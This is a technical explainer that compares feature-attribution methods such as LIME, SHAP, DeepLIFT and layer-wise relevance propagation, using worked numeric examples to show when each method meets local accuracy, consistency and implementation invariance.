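No other finite weights would have fixed this. In each row of the table, the weight times the error is 1/9 or −1/9. Least squares requires the weighted errors to sum to zero over all coalitions, over those that contain x₁, and over those that contain x₂, and with two features the only pattern that satisfies all three conditions is e, −e, −e, e. Since g has no interaction, the errors must also cancel the model's interaction, I. Together these conditions give

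error at the full input = −I / [ w(full) × (sum of 1/w over the four coalitions) ]

Here I = −1 and the sum is 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, so the error is 1/9. With finite positive weights, the error is zero only if I is zero. The Shapley kernel removes the error by giving the full input infinite weight.

With three or more features, the errors from different interactions can cancel at the full input, so an explanation may be locally accurate by chance. A method satisfies local accuracy only if its explanations are locally accurate for every model.

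The size of the failure depends a lot on the kernel. LIME's default kernel for images, applied to all four coalitions without a penalty, gives scores of about 1.001 and −0.999 and a total of 1.0003. The total is nearly correct, but φ₀ is 0.998 where the model's output is 0, because the empty coalition has a weight of only 0.0003 and the regression puts nearly all of the error there. The conference version of the SHAP paper requires φ₀ to equal that output, and by that standard the explanation is badly wrong. Its scores are almost exactly the occlusion scores, 1 and −1.

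### Consistency

Consistency can't fail with only two features. For any positive weights, each score is a weighted average of the feature's two marginal contributions, in proportions that don't depend on the model, so if both contributions rise, the score rises too. In the fit above, x₁ contributes 2 when added first and 1 when added second, and its score is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3.

With three features, weighted least squares can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. For example, a model might output 1 when the second and third features are both present and 0 otherwise, so that f = z₂z₃ and the first feature has no effect. If the full coalition has a weight of 4 and every other coalition has a weight of 1, least squares gives x₂ and x₃ scores of 0.575 each and gives the unused x₁ a score of 0.075.

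For a constant model that always returns 0, the regression fits perfectly with every score at zero. The marginal contributions of x₁ are zero in both this model and the previous one, so consistency, applied in both directions, requires x₁ to get the same score in both. But x₁ gets 0.075 in the previous model and 0 in the constant one.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The explanation has no term for the product z₂z₃, and the extra weight on the full coalition makes that product correlate with x₁. Coalitions with both other features make up 4/7 of the weight among coalitions that contain x₁, but only 1/4 among those that don't. The terms for x₂ and x₃ account for most but not all of this correlation, and the regression assigns some of the remainder to x₁.

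A weight of 4 on one coalition is an artificial choice, but LIME's default image kernel also violates consistency. For three features, its weights are 1, 0.764, 0.240 and 0.0003 when zero, one, two and three features are missing. Repeating the calculation with these weights gives the unused feature about 0.008 and the other two 0.769 each. The unused feature's score is only about a hundredth of the others, too small to mislead a reader. The failure of local accuracy is the larger problem in this example, because the total is 0.92 where the model gives 1.

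### When LIME is consistent

With some kernels, an unused feature always gets a score of zero. If the weight falls by the same factor for each missing feature, as in the halving example, an unpenalized fit over all coalitions is always consistent.

Marichal and Mathonet explain this by treating the weights as probabilities. Scale them to sum to 1, and read each one as the chance that its coalition forms. A constant factor of r per missing feature then means that each feature joins independently with probability p = 1/(1 + r). Because the features are independent, the presence of one tells us nothing about the others, and the bias described above cannot arise. The score of feature i is the average output with i present minus the average output with i absent, which works out as

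φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of p^|S| (1 − p)^(M − 1 − |S|) × [ fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S) ]

This is a weighted Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf proposed the original in 1965 to measure voting power. It averages a voter's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight, which corresponds to p = ½. Hammer and Holzman proved in 1992 that unweighted least squares gives this original value, and Ding and colleagues later solved the weighted regression for players who join independently.

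The formula averages marginal contributions with fixed, positive weights, so a feature's score can't fall if none of its marginal contributions fall. But the scores need not add up to the right total. In the running example, the scores are 2 − p and −p, and the explanation exceeds the model's output by (1 − p)². The excess is 1/9 for the halving kernel, where p = ⅔, and 1/4 when all coalitions count equally.

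Marichal and Mathonet also show that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over every p from 0 to 1. Averaging 2 − p over that range gives 1.5, and averaging −p gives −0.5. A kernel with a constant factor thus uses a single value of p, whereas the Shapley formula weights all values equally.

Keeping a kernel like this but forcing the explanation to match the model at the empty and full coalitions repairs local accuracy but breaks consistency. For f = z₂z₃ with halving weights, the constrained fit gives the unused feature an attribution of −1/9. The next table shows the results for this model.

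| Weights with 0, 1, 2 and 3 features missing | φ₀ | Unused x₁ | x₂ and x₃, each | Total (model: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | −0.325 | 0.075 | 0.575 | 0.900 |
| 1, 0.764, 0.240, 0.0003 (LIME for images) | −0.627 | 0.008 | 0.769 | 0.919 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | −0.444 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| the same, forced to match at both ends | 0 | −0.111 | 0.556 | 1 |
| infinite, 1/3, 1/3, infinite (Shapley kernel) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

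### LIME for tables

The constant-factor case is LIME's default for tables. The squared Euclidean distance between two lists of zeros and ones is the number of places where they differ, so the exponential kernel shrinks by the same factor for each changed column.

The most careful study of this version is by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. They prove that as the number of copies grows, LIME's scores settle on values given by an explicit formula, provided that the model's output is bounded and the regression has no penalty. They don't mention Banzhaf, but their formula is a weighted Banzhaf value, where a missing feature is one that has moved to a different bin. The value of p depends on the sampling as well as on the kernel. With four bins and ten columns, the package's default width gives p ≈ 0.27, barely above the 0.25 that random sampling alone would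 produce. (Garreau and von Luxburg print the default width as √(0.75M), where the documentation has 0.75√M, but their theorem holds for any width.)

LIME gives a score of zero to features that the model doesn't use. When two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two models. For a linear model, each score is proportional to the model's own coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg checked the first property by training a model that didn't use six columns of a wine dataset. Over repeated runs, LIME's scores for those six columns were zero apart from sampling noise.

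Local accuracy fails, and the reason they give doesn't involve interactions. LIME's explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, so two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from noise. If the model's outputs for them differ, a single explanation can't match both.

The bins cause another problem that no choice of weights would solve. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model at a point near the middle of evenly spread data. LIME gave the features sizeable scores with four bins, but scores close to zero with five. An odd number of bins puts the input in a central bin, whose average is about the same as the average of all the others, so moving to a random other bin barely changes a linear model's output on average. In the SHAP paper's terms, this is a fault in the mapping hₓ, and Shapley values that used the same mapping would have it too.

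### "And/or"

Lundberg and Lee say, both for methods in general and for LIME, that local accuracy "and/or" consistency must fail when scores aren't Shapley values. The general claim is too strong unless symmetry is assumed, but the inference is sound for LIME because its kernels depend only on how many features are missing and are therefore symmetric.

LIME's kernel for tables, without a penalty or a limit on features, breaks only local accuracy, while its kernel for images breaks both local accuracy and consistency. For images with many patches, the violation of consistency is probably tiny. If an image has 100 patches and a fair coin decides whether to keep each one, almost every copy keeps between 35 and 65 of them. In that range, LIME's weight falls by roughly 3% for each further missing patch. Because this factor is nearly constant, the scores should be close to a weighted Banzhaf value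 with p ≈ 0.51.

### What the penalty and the sampling add

These results assume that the regression is fitted to every coalition and has no penalty. In practice, LIME meets neither assumption, and some of these departures matter more than others.

The ridge penalty hardly matters at the default settings. It pulls every score towards zero, so in principle it breaks local accuracy even for a model without interactions. But the penalty has a fixed size, while the error term grows with the number of copies. For 1,000 copies of an image with weights of around one half, the penalty shrinks the scores by about 1%. With 5,000 copies, Garreau and von Luxburg found no visible difference between ridge and ordinary least squares at the default penalty of 1, but the scores shrank noticeably when they raised it to 1,000. A very narrow kernel has a similar effect, because most weights are then close to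 zero and the penalty dominates.

Limiting the number of features is more serious, because it can break consistency even when the model is additive. Suppose LIME is limited to one feature. For the model 2z₁ + z₂, it keeps the first feature and gives it a score of 2. If the model changes to 2z₁ + 3z₂, LIME keeps the second feature and drops the first. The first feature's score falls to 0, even though it still adds 2 to every coalition it joins. The same can happen to the tenth feature when LIME is limited to ten.

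Random sampling adds noise, so two runs on the same input give different scores. Twenty features have over a million coalitions, and 5,000 copies can cover only a small part of them. In a finite sample, some features will be present together more often than expected, which can give an unused feature a small score even with a constant-factor kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their method as fairly robust to such noise. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend taking as many copies as possible, and their own experiments usually report 100 runs.

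Using more perturbed copies of the input removes only the noise in LIME's estimates, not the gap between them and the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee compared LIME with SHAP on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times at every sample size, and found that LIME's values could differ significantly from the SHAP values.

Sampling also has a systematic effect, because a coalition's effective weight in the regression is its kernel weight multiplied by how often LIME draws it. Fair coin tosses make all coalitions equally likely, so they leave the relative weights unchanged. The procedure in the original paper first picks how many features to keep, which makes some coalitions more likely than others. Suppose that with three features LIME keeps one, two or three with equal probability, and that the kernel is flat. The full coalition then comes up three times as often as any other non-empty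 coalition, and the empty one never does. For f = z₂z₃, the unused feature gets a score of 1/6, more than twice its score in the artificial example above. A flat kernel is the simplest constant-factor kernel, so this failure comes entirely from the sampling.

### Is LIME trying to divide up the output?

A defender of LIME could object that it was never meant to divide a prediction among the features. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means that the explanation should match the model's behavior near the input. In an example included with their package, a text classifier gives a document a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have scores of 0.14 and 0.12. The user is meant to read these scores as a forecast that removing both words would lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. They report that the actual result is close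 to this. The forecast starts from the model's real output, so the scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

By this standard, LIME's weights are better than the Shapley kernel. In the running example with halving weights, the weighted squared error is 1/9 for LIME's fit and 1/4 for the Shapley values. LIME's error has to be lower, since LIME minimizes exactly that error. The gap arises because the Shapley kernel gives a coalition with only one feature present as much weight as one with only one feature missing, which is hard to call local.

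Dividing up a model's output and approximating the model locally can give very different results, as an example from Lundberg and Lee shows. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. LIME's image kernel, applied to all four coalitions without a penalty, gives each symptom about −3. These values make no sense as shares of a total of 2, but they correctly describe what happens nearby, because curing either symptom would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to assign credit for the score to the two symptoms, the answers agreed much better with SHAP. But asking people to assign credit already favours the method that divides up the output, so the result is weak evidence against LIME as a local approximation.

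LIME's default settings weaken this defence, however, because they aren't very local. For a table with ten columns, p ≈ 0.27 means that LIME estimates each feature's effect mostly from inputs where about three quarters of the other features have changed. For an image with 100 patches, about half of the other patches are missing. The sample includes the full image, but almost never includes copies with only one or two patches switched off. Garreau and von Luxburg remark that when the default width is large, the kernel is redundant and LIME might as well give every copy the same weight.

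Garreau and von Luxburg also find that LIME makes errors a local method shouldn't make. They trained a decision tree on a function that is flat except for a single bump, then used LIME to explain the tree's predictions for inputs far from the bump. If such an input shared a bin with the bump along one feature, LIME still gave that feature a large score, although the model was flat all around the input. They expect this to be less visible with many features, where such alignments are rarer. Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), proves that the error of LIME's fit at the input is in general bounded away from zero.

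Narrowing the kernel makes LIME more local, but it can also reverse the explanation. In the sickness example, a constant-factor kernel gives each symptom a score of 5 − 8p. The score is positive for a wide kernel with p = ½ and negative for any kernel narrow enough to raise p above ⅝. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this change of sign in a model trained on the wine data and called it worrying, since a user would draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations. They advise choosing a large width, which keeps the scores stable but sacrifices the locality that LIME was designed to provide.

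## How do DeepLIFT and relevance propagation fit the additive form?

DeepLIFT and LRP each start with one number at the top of the network, divide it among the neurons in the layer below, and repeat this layer by layer until every input feature has a share, whereas LIME fits g to the model's outputs. DeepLIFT divides the difference between the output at x and the output at a baseline, so its scores fit the additive form with the baseline output as the constant term. LRP divides the output itself, and how well its scores fit depends on the network's biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs.

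Written as a network, the running example has two first-layer neurons, which return a₁ = max(0, x₁) and a₂ = max(0, x₂). The output neuron computes z = a₁ − a₂ − 1, where −1 is the network's only bias, and returns y = max(0, z). All three neurons use the activation function max(0, input), known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

### How DeepLIFT divides a difference

DeepLIFT runs the network on x and on the baseline and records every neuron's value both times. It then works with the differences, written Δ.

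| Quantity | At (3, 1) | At the baseline (0, 0) | Difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its difference. So a₁ contributes 3 to Δz and a₂ contributes −1, for a total of 2. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and gets no score.

Shrikumar and colleagues offer two rules for an activation function. The simpler one, the Rescale rule, uses the ratio Δy/Δz, which is ½ here. They call such a ratio a multiplier and compare it to a partial derivative taken over a finite step instead of an infinitely small one. When Δz is close to zero, they use the ordinary gradient. Multipliers also obey a chain rule, so we can multiply them along each path through the network and add the results. The multiplier from x₁ to the output is 1 × 1 × ½, and x₁ differs from its baseline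 by 3, so its score is 1.5. For x₂ the score is 1 × (−1) × ½ × 1 = −0.5.

These happen to equal the Shapley values, but the Rescale rule does not always produce them. At the input (4, 1), it gives about 2.67 and −0.67, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5.

The second rule, RevealCancel, tracks positive and negative contributions separately. Let Δz⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to Δz, Δz⁻ the sum of the negative ones, and z⁰ the value of z at the baseline. For an activation function h, the share of the positive part is

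Δy⁺ = ½ [h(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − h(z⁰)] + ½ [h(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − h(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

and the share of the negative part has the same form with the signs swapped. This is a Shapley value for two players inside a single neuron. At (4, 1), adding the positive part first raises the output by 3, and adding it second raises it by 2, so it gets 2.5. The negative part gets −0.5. RevealCancel matches the Shapley values of the whole model here because each part comes from just one feature. When several features contribute to the same part, they share its credit in proportion to their contributions.

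Shrikumar and colleagues motivate RevealCancel with a network that computes the minimum of two inputs as i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). With inputs of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives the smaller input all the credit, while RevealCancel gives each input 0.5. They call the Rescale result misleading because a minimum depends on both inputs. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the preference for an equal split on the same function "somewhat subjective". Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and also credits only the smaller input.

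RevealCancel did better than Rescale at picking out the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from another. On simulated DNA sequences, however, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores by using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the earlier, convolutional layers. They suspect this is because RevealCancel can pass credit through early neurons that don't fire, whose input may just be noise.

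### DeepLIFT's base value

Both rules divide each neuron's difference completely, and the chain rule preserves the totals from layer to layer. With r for the baseline and Cᵢ for the contribution of feature i, the result is summation-to-delta:

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_M = f(x) − f(r)

Moving f(r) to the other side of the equation gives the additive form, with φᵢ = Cᵢ and φ₀ = f(r). The explanation then matches the model when every feature is present and when every feature is missing. A feature that equals its baseline value has a difference of zero, so its score is zero. DeepLIFT therefore satisfies local accuracy and missingness, as Lundberg and Lee say.

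The base value has a clear meaning, but it depends on two choices the user makes, one of which is the baseline. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues use either the average frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence. With shuffled copies, they average the scores over the copies, and φ₀ becomes the model's average output on them.

The other choice is which output to explain. Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and both baselines are zero, so the baseline output is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost 1 and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so each gets only 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the sum that goes into the sigmoid. The scores then add up to the change in that sum, not the change in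 the probability that the user sees.

Summation-to-delta also requires a suitable rule for every operation in the network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the property can fail when a network multiplies two neurons together, as some recurrent networks do. In their example, max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂), the output at (3, 2) is 2 × 2 = 4, with a baseline of zero. Treating the product with ordinary gradients gives each feature a score of 4, which counts the product twice. An earlier version of DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described in *Not Just A Black Box*, splits the joint effect of a product in half, so each feature gets 2 and the scores correctly sum to 4.

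### How LRP divides an output

LRP starts with the relevance of the output neuron, which is f(x), and sends it down the network in messages. Let xᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ its weight into neuron j in the layer above, and bⱼ the bias of neuron j. Neuron i then feeds zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ into neuron j, whose total input is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule of Bach and colleagues sends neuron i the message

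Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives from all the neurons above it.

In the running example, the output neuron has a relevance of 1 and a total input of 1. It receives 3 from a₁ and −1 from a₂, so the messages are 3 and −1. Each first-layer neuron has only one input and passes all its relevance to it, so x₁ scores 3 and x₂ scores −1. These scores sum to 2, but the conservation principle requires the relevance in every layer to sum to the output, which is 1.

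The bias causes the discrepancy. It counts towards the denominator zⱼ but receives no message. Bach and colleagues derive the effect for a single neuron:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

With a bias of −1 and a total input of 1, the factor is 2. They say that the bias absorbs the missing relevance or injects the extra, and claim only that the rule approximates conservation. This is a little awkward, because they define LRP by conservation. In a network with biases, the basic rule meets their definition only if the missing or extra relevance is accounted for.

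Their other two rules deal with messages that can become enormous when zⱼ is close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, or subtracts it if zⱼ is negative. This keeps the messages bounded, but ε also absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it. With ε = 0.1 at every neuron, the scores in the running example are about 2.64 and −0.83, for a total of 1.81.

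The alpha-beta rule separates positive and negative inputs:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive inputs to neuron j, plus its bias if that is positive, and zⱼ⁻ is the same sum for the negative ones. The user chooses the weights α and β for the positive and negative parts. At the output neuron of the running example, zⱼ⁺ is 3 and zⱼ⁻ is −2. Choosing α = 2 and β = −1 gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −0.5. Choosing ½ for both gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25, so x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output.

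### Is LRP a special case of DeepLIFT?

Lundberg and Lee include LRP on the grounds that it is DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues make the weaker claim that the two methods give "similar results" when every reference activation is zero, which is the case if the network has no biases and the baseline is all zeros. They say DeepLIFT does better because biases are often non-zero in practice.

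Ancona and colleagues later proved that the epsilon rule, with ε small enough to ignore, gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero when their input is zero. ReLU meets the second condition, as does tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The sigmoid doesn't, because it outputs 0.5 at zero.

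The table shows whether the claim holds for the running example and for a copy without the −1. For the alpha-beta rows, each first-layer neuron passes its relevance directly to its single input.

| Rule | Scores without the bias (output 2) | Scores with the bias (output 1) | Total with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (2.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
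| LRP, basic rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = −1 | (4, −2) | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| LRP, α = β = ½ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.75 |

Without the bias, the Rescale rule and the basic LRP rule agree, as the theorem implies. RevealCancel and the alpha-beta rule produce different attributions, so the equivalence holds for only one version of each method. All five rules conserve the total in this case, so conservation alone does not determine the attributions.

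With the bias, the equivalence fails. One could restore it by taking the word "fixed" literally and overwriting the baseline value of z, which is really −1 in the running example, with 0. The Rescale multiplier then becomes 1/1 instead of 1/2, and DeepLIFT returns (3, −1), just like basic LRP. This works in general because, with all references at zero, the Rescale multiplier is the ratio of a neuron's output to its total input, which is what basic LRP uses. But the modified method no longer satisfies summation-to-delta, because the contributions to z sum to 2, while z minus its overwritten reference is 1. Lundberg and Lee relied on summation-to-delta to say that DeepLIFT fits the additive form with φ₀ = f(r), so they can't use that argument for LRP.

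The table also shows that the Rescale rule violates consistency. Adding the bias changes the score of x₂ from −1 to −0.5, even though the bias doesn't affect the marginal contributions of x₂. Basic LRP passes this comparison but fails local accuracy.

### LRP and gradient times input

If every activation function is a ReLU, the basic LRP rule is also equivalent to multiplying each feature's gradient by its value, even if the network has biases. Both methods give (3, −1) in the running example.

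Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in the 2016 preprint, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. An active ReLU returns its total input unchanged, so its activation equals the zⱼ in the denominator of its messages. At the output neuron, the relevance is also the activation, so dividing by zⱼ cancels it and leaves each neuron below with its own activation times a weight. One layer further down, that activation cancels in the same way and the product gains another weight. Inactive neurons have an activation of zero and receive no relevance. The relevance of each input is therefore its value times the gradient, which is the sum, over all active paths from that input to the output, of the product of the weights along each path.

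The result holds only if the denominator includes the bias, since otherwise zⱼ wouldn't cancel. Also, ε must be negligible, and relevance must start at a neuron whose output is linear or a ReLU. The result still holds for networks with max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values.

For other activation functions, the two methods give different results. Basic LRP uses the ratio of the function's output to its input, while the gradient uses its slope. For tanh at an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07. For a sigmoid at an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope never exceeds 0.25 at any input. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoids, LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and failed to produce meaningful explanations.

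### What to do with the bias

Conservation requires the scores to add up to f(x), so φ₀ = 0 in the additive form. This is reasonable if the model outputs zero when every feature is missing, which is always true of a ReLU network without biases if missing features are set to zero, but it is not reasonable in general. For example, a single neuron that computes max(0, 2 − x) outputs 1 at x = 1. Strict conservation gives x a score of 1 because x is the only feature, even though x lowered the output from 2 to 1. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives x a score of −1 and has a base value of 2.

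People who use LRP have handled the bias in several ways, and each changes the total or the scores. The basic rule keeps the bias in the denominator and drops its share of the relevance. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) presents a similar variant, with the bias only in the denominator, and says the denominator ensures conservation, which it can't do if the bias's share is dropped. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) more carefully states that conservation holds except for what the biases and the stabilizing term absorb.

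Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share among the inputs if necessary. Splitting it equally in the running example gives 2.5 and −1.5, which sum to 1. For a linear classifier with V features, they propose adding b/V to each feature's own term. This corrects the total but violates missingness, because a feature that contributes nothing still gets b/V.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator also conserves the total. In the running example it gives (1.5, −0.5), the same as DeepLIFT, because without the bias the inputs to the output neuron sum to 2, which equals Δz. But for max(0, 2 − x) it gives an implausible score of 1. If a neuron's inputs are all zero and its output comes entirely from the bias, the rule divides zero by zero.

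One can also get exact conservation by training the model with its biases set to zero, as *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) mentions. This constrains the model, though, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing network.

The remaining option is to give the bias a score of its own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that for any ReLU network

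f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. The first sum is the total of the basic LRP scores, and the second is exactly what LRP leaves out. In the running example they are 2 and −1. Srinivas and Fleuret keep a separate score for each bias instead of adding them up. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) also keeps the bias term, as an extra column next to the gradient-times-input scores, so that each row adds up to an output of the network.

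Using the second sum as φ₀ makes the LRP explanation locally accurate, but φ₀ is then the constant term of the linear function that the network computes near x, rather than the output with every feature missing. In the running example, that function is x₁ − x₂ − 1, so φ₀ is −1, while the output with every feature missing is 0. This φ₀ changes whenever a different set of neurons becomes active, a dependence that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also notes. At (0.5, 1), for example, the output neuron is off and φ₀ is 0. DeepLIFT's φ₀ stays at f(r) for every input explained with the same baseline.

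The two base values can lead to opposite explanations. Take 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline has φ₀ = 0 and gives x a score of 1. Basic LRP gives x a score of 0 and assigns the whole output to the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to criticize gradients, and say that both DeepLIFT and LRP avoid the problem. This is wrong for the basic LRP rule, which in a ReLU network equals the gradient times the input, because the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

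Biases can also make scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of −10. At x = 10, the output and the gradient-times-input score are both zero. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1. In their DNA experiments, gradient times input, which they used as a stand-in for LRP, sometimes gave unduly high scores to weak matches to a pattern. They attribute this to the same jump.

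It is hard to say how large the effect is in typical networks. Srinivas and Fleuret report that in practical networks the biases hidden inside batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using running averages, are often much larger than the explicit ones. So the bias terms are probably too large to ignore.

### What the explanations predict for other coalitions

DeepLIFT runs the network on x and on the baseline, and LRP runs it only on x. Neither runs it on an input with some features present and others missing. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule comes closest, since it considers the positive inputs without the negative ones, but only within one neuron at a time. The mapping hₓ that Lundberg and Lee assign to these methods is therefore barely used to compute the scores, whereas LIME uses its mapping to build altered inputs.

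The next table compares the values each explanation implies in the running example. The LIME column comes from the earlier fit whose weights halve with each missing feature.

| Features present | Model | LIME | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Basic LRP, φ₀ = 0 | Basic LRP, φ₀ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
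| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

LIME's approximation is fairly close in every row but exact in none. DeepLIFT is exact in the first and last rows by design, but its rules don't constrain the two rows between them. With φ₀ = −1, the LRP explanation is the running example without its outer max. It takes the linear function that applies near x and extends it to inputs where the output neuron would be off.

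DeepLIFT and LRP were never meant to predict these values, so calling g an approximation of the model adds no information beyond the scores, except at the one or two inputs where g's total matches the model's output.

Ancona and colleagues tested the predictions afterwards. A method satisfies what they call Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. Summation-to-delta with a zero baseline is the case where n is the total number of features. They prove that DeepLIFT, LRP and the other methods they study satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly. For other models, they measured how well the summed scores correlate with the actual changes, using 100 random sets of features for each input and each value of n.

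The results depended heavily on the model. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations, which suggests that the network was almost linear. For Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the methods classed as gradient-based, including DeepLIFT and LRP, were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Correlation is also lenient about scale, since it would not change if LRP's scores were all twice as large as they should be.

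## Can DeepLIFT and relevance propagation be recovered from a model's outputs alone?

Anyone who knows a model's output for every coalition of features can compute its Shapley values without looking inside the model. The same is true of the scores LIME would give if it fitted its regression to all coalitions instead of a random sample. DeepLIFT and LRP also use the values of the neurons between the input and the output, so two networks with the same outputs can get different scores. This is awkward for the unification because the SHAP paper's properties are defined only in terms of the model's outputs on coalitions.

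### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. They justify this by defining attribution as assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features, which doesn't involve how the network computes the output. They had introduced the idea a few months earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016).

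Their counterexample pairs the running example with a second network:

late threshold: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

early threshold: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The first network subtracts 1 in the output neuron, and the second subtracts it in the neuron that reads x₁. If x₁ is at least 1, both networks compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − max(0, x₂)). If x₁ is less than 1, the total input to the output neuron is zero or negative in both, so both return 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input.

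Below, we apply DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to each network at x = (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Each arrow points from the value at the baseline to the value at x.

| Step | Late threshold | Early threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that reads x₁ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Multiplier from x₁ to this neuron | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Neuron that reads x₂ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Multiplier from x₂ to this neuron | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
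| Total input to the output neuron | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Output | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Multiplier of the output neuron | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x₂ | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

The threshold removes one unit of the increase in x₁. With the late threshold, this happens after the output neuron has combined the two features, so Rescale halves both contributions. With the early threshold, only x₁'s contribution falls by one unit, and x₂'s remains −1.

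Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say fails for ratios of differences such as DeepLIFT's multipliers. They write that Δf/Δg generally differs from Δf/Δh × Δh/Δg, but if h is a single number, Δh cancels and the two are equal. The rule fails only when a neuron has several inputs, as the output neuron does here, and the method has to split one ratio among them.

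### Which rules fail the test

For LRP, Sundararajan and colleagues report the same scores as for DeepLIFT, (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), and conclude that LRP breaks implementation invariance too. They don't explain how they treated the bias, but their scores match a rule that leaves it out of every denominator. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues includes the bias in the denominators and gives (3, −1) on both networks.

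This agreement is expected because, in a ReLU network, basic LRP equals the gradient times the input, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Basic LRP is therefore implementation invariant in these networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim that LRP fails implementation invariance but does not mention this exception.

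| Method | Late threshold | Early threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
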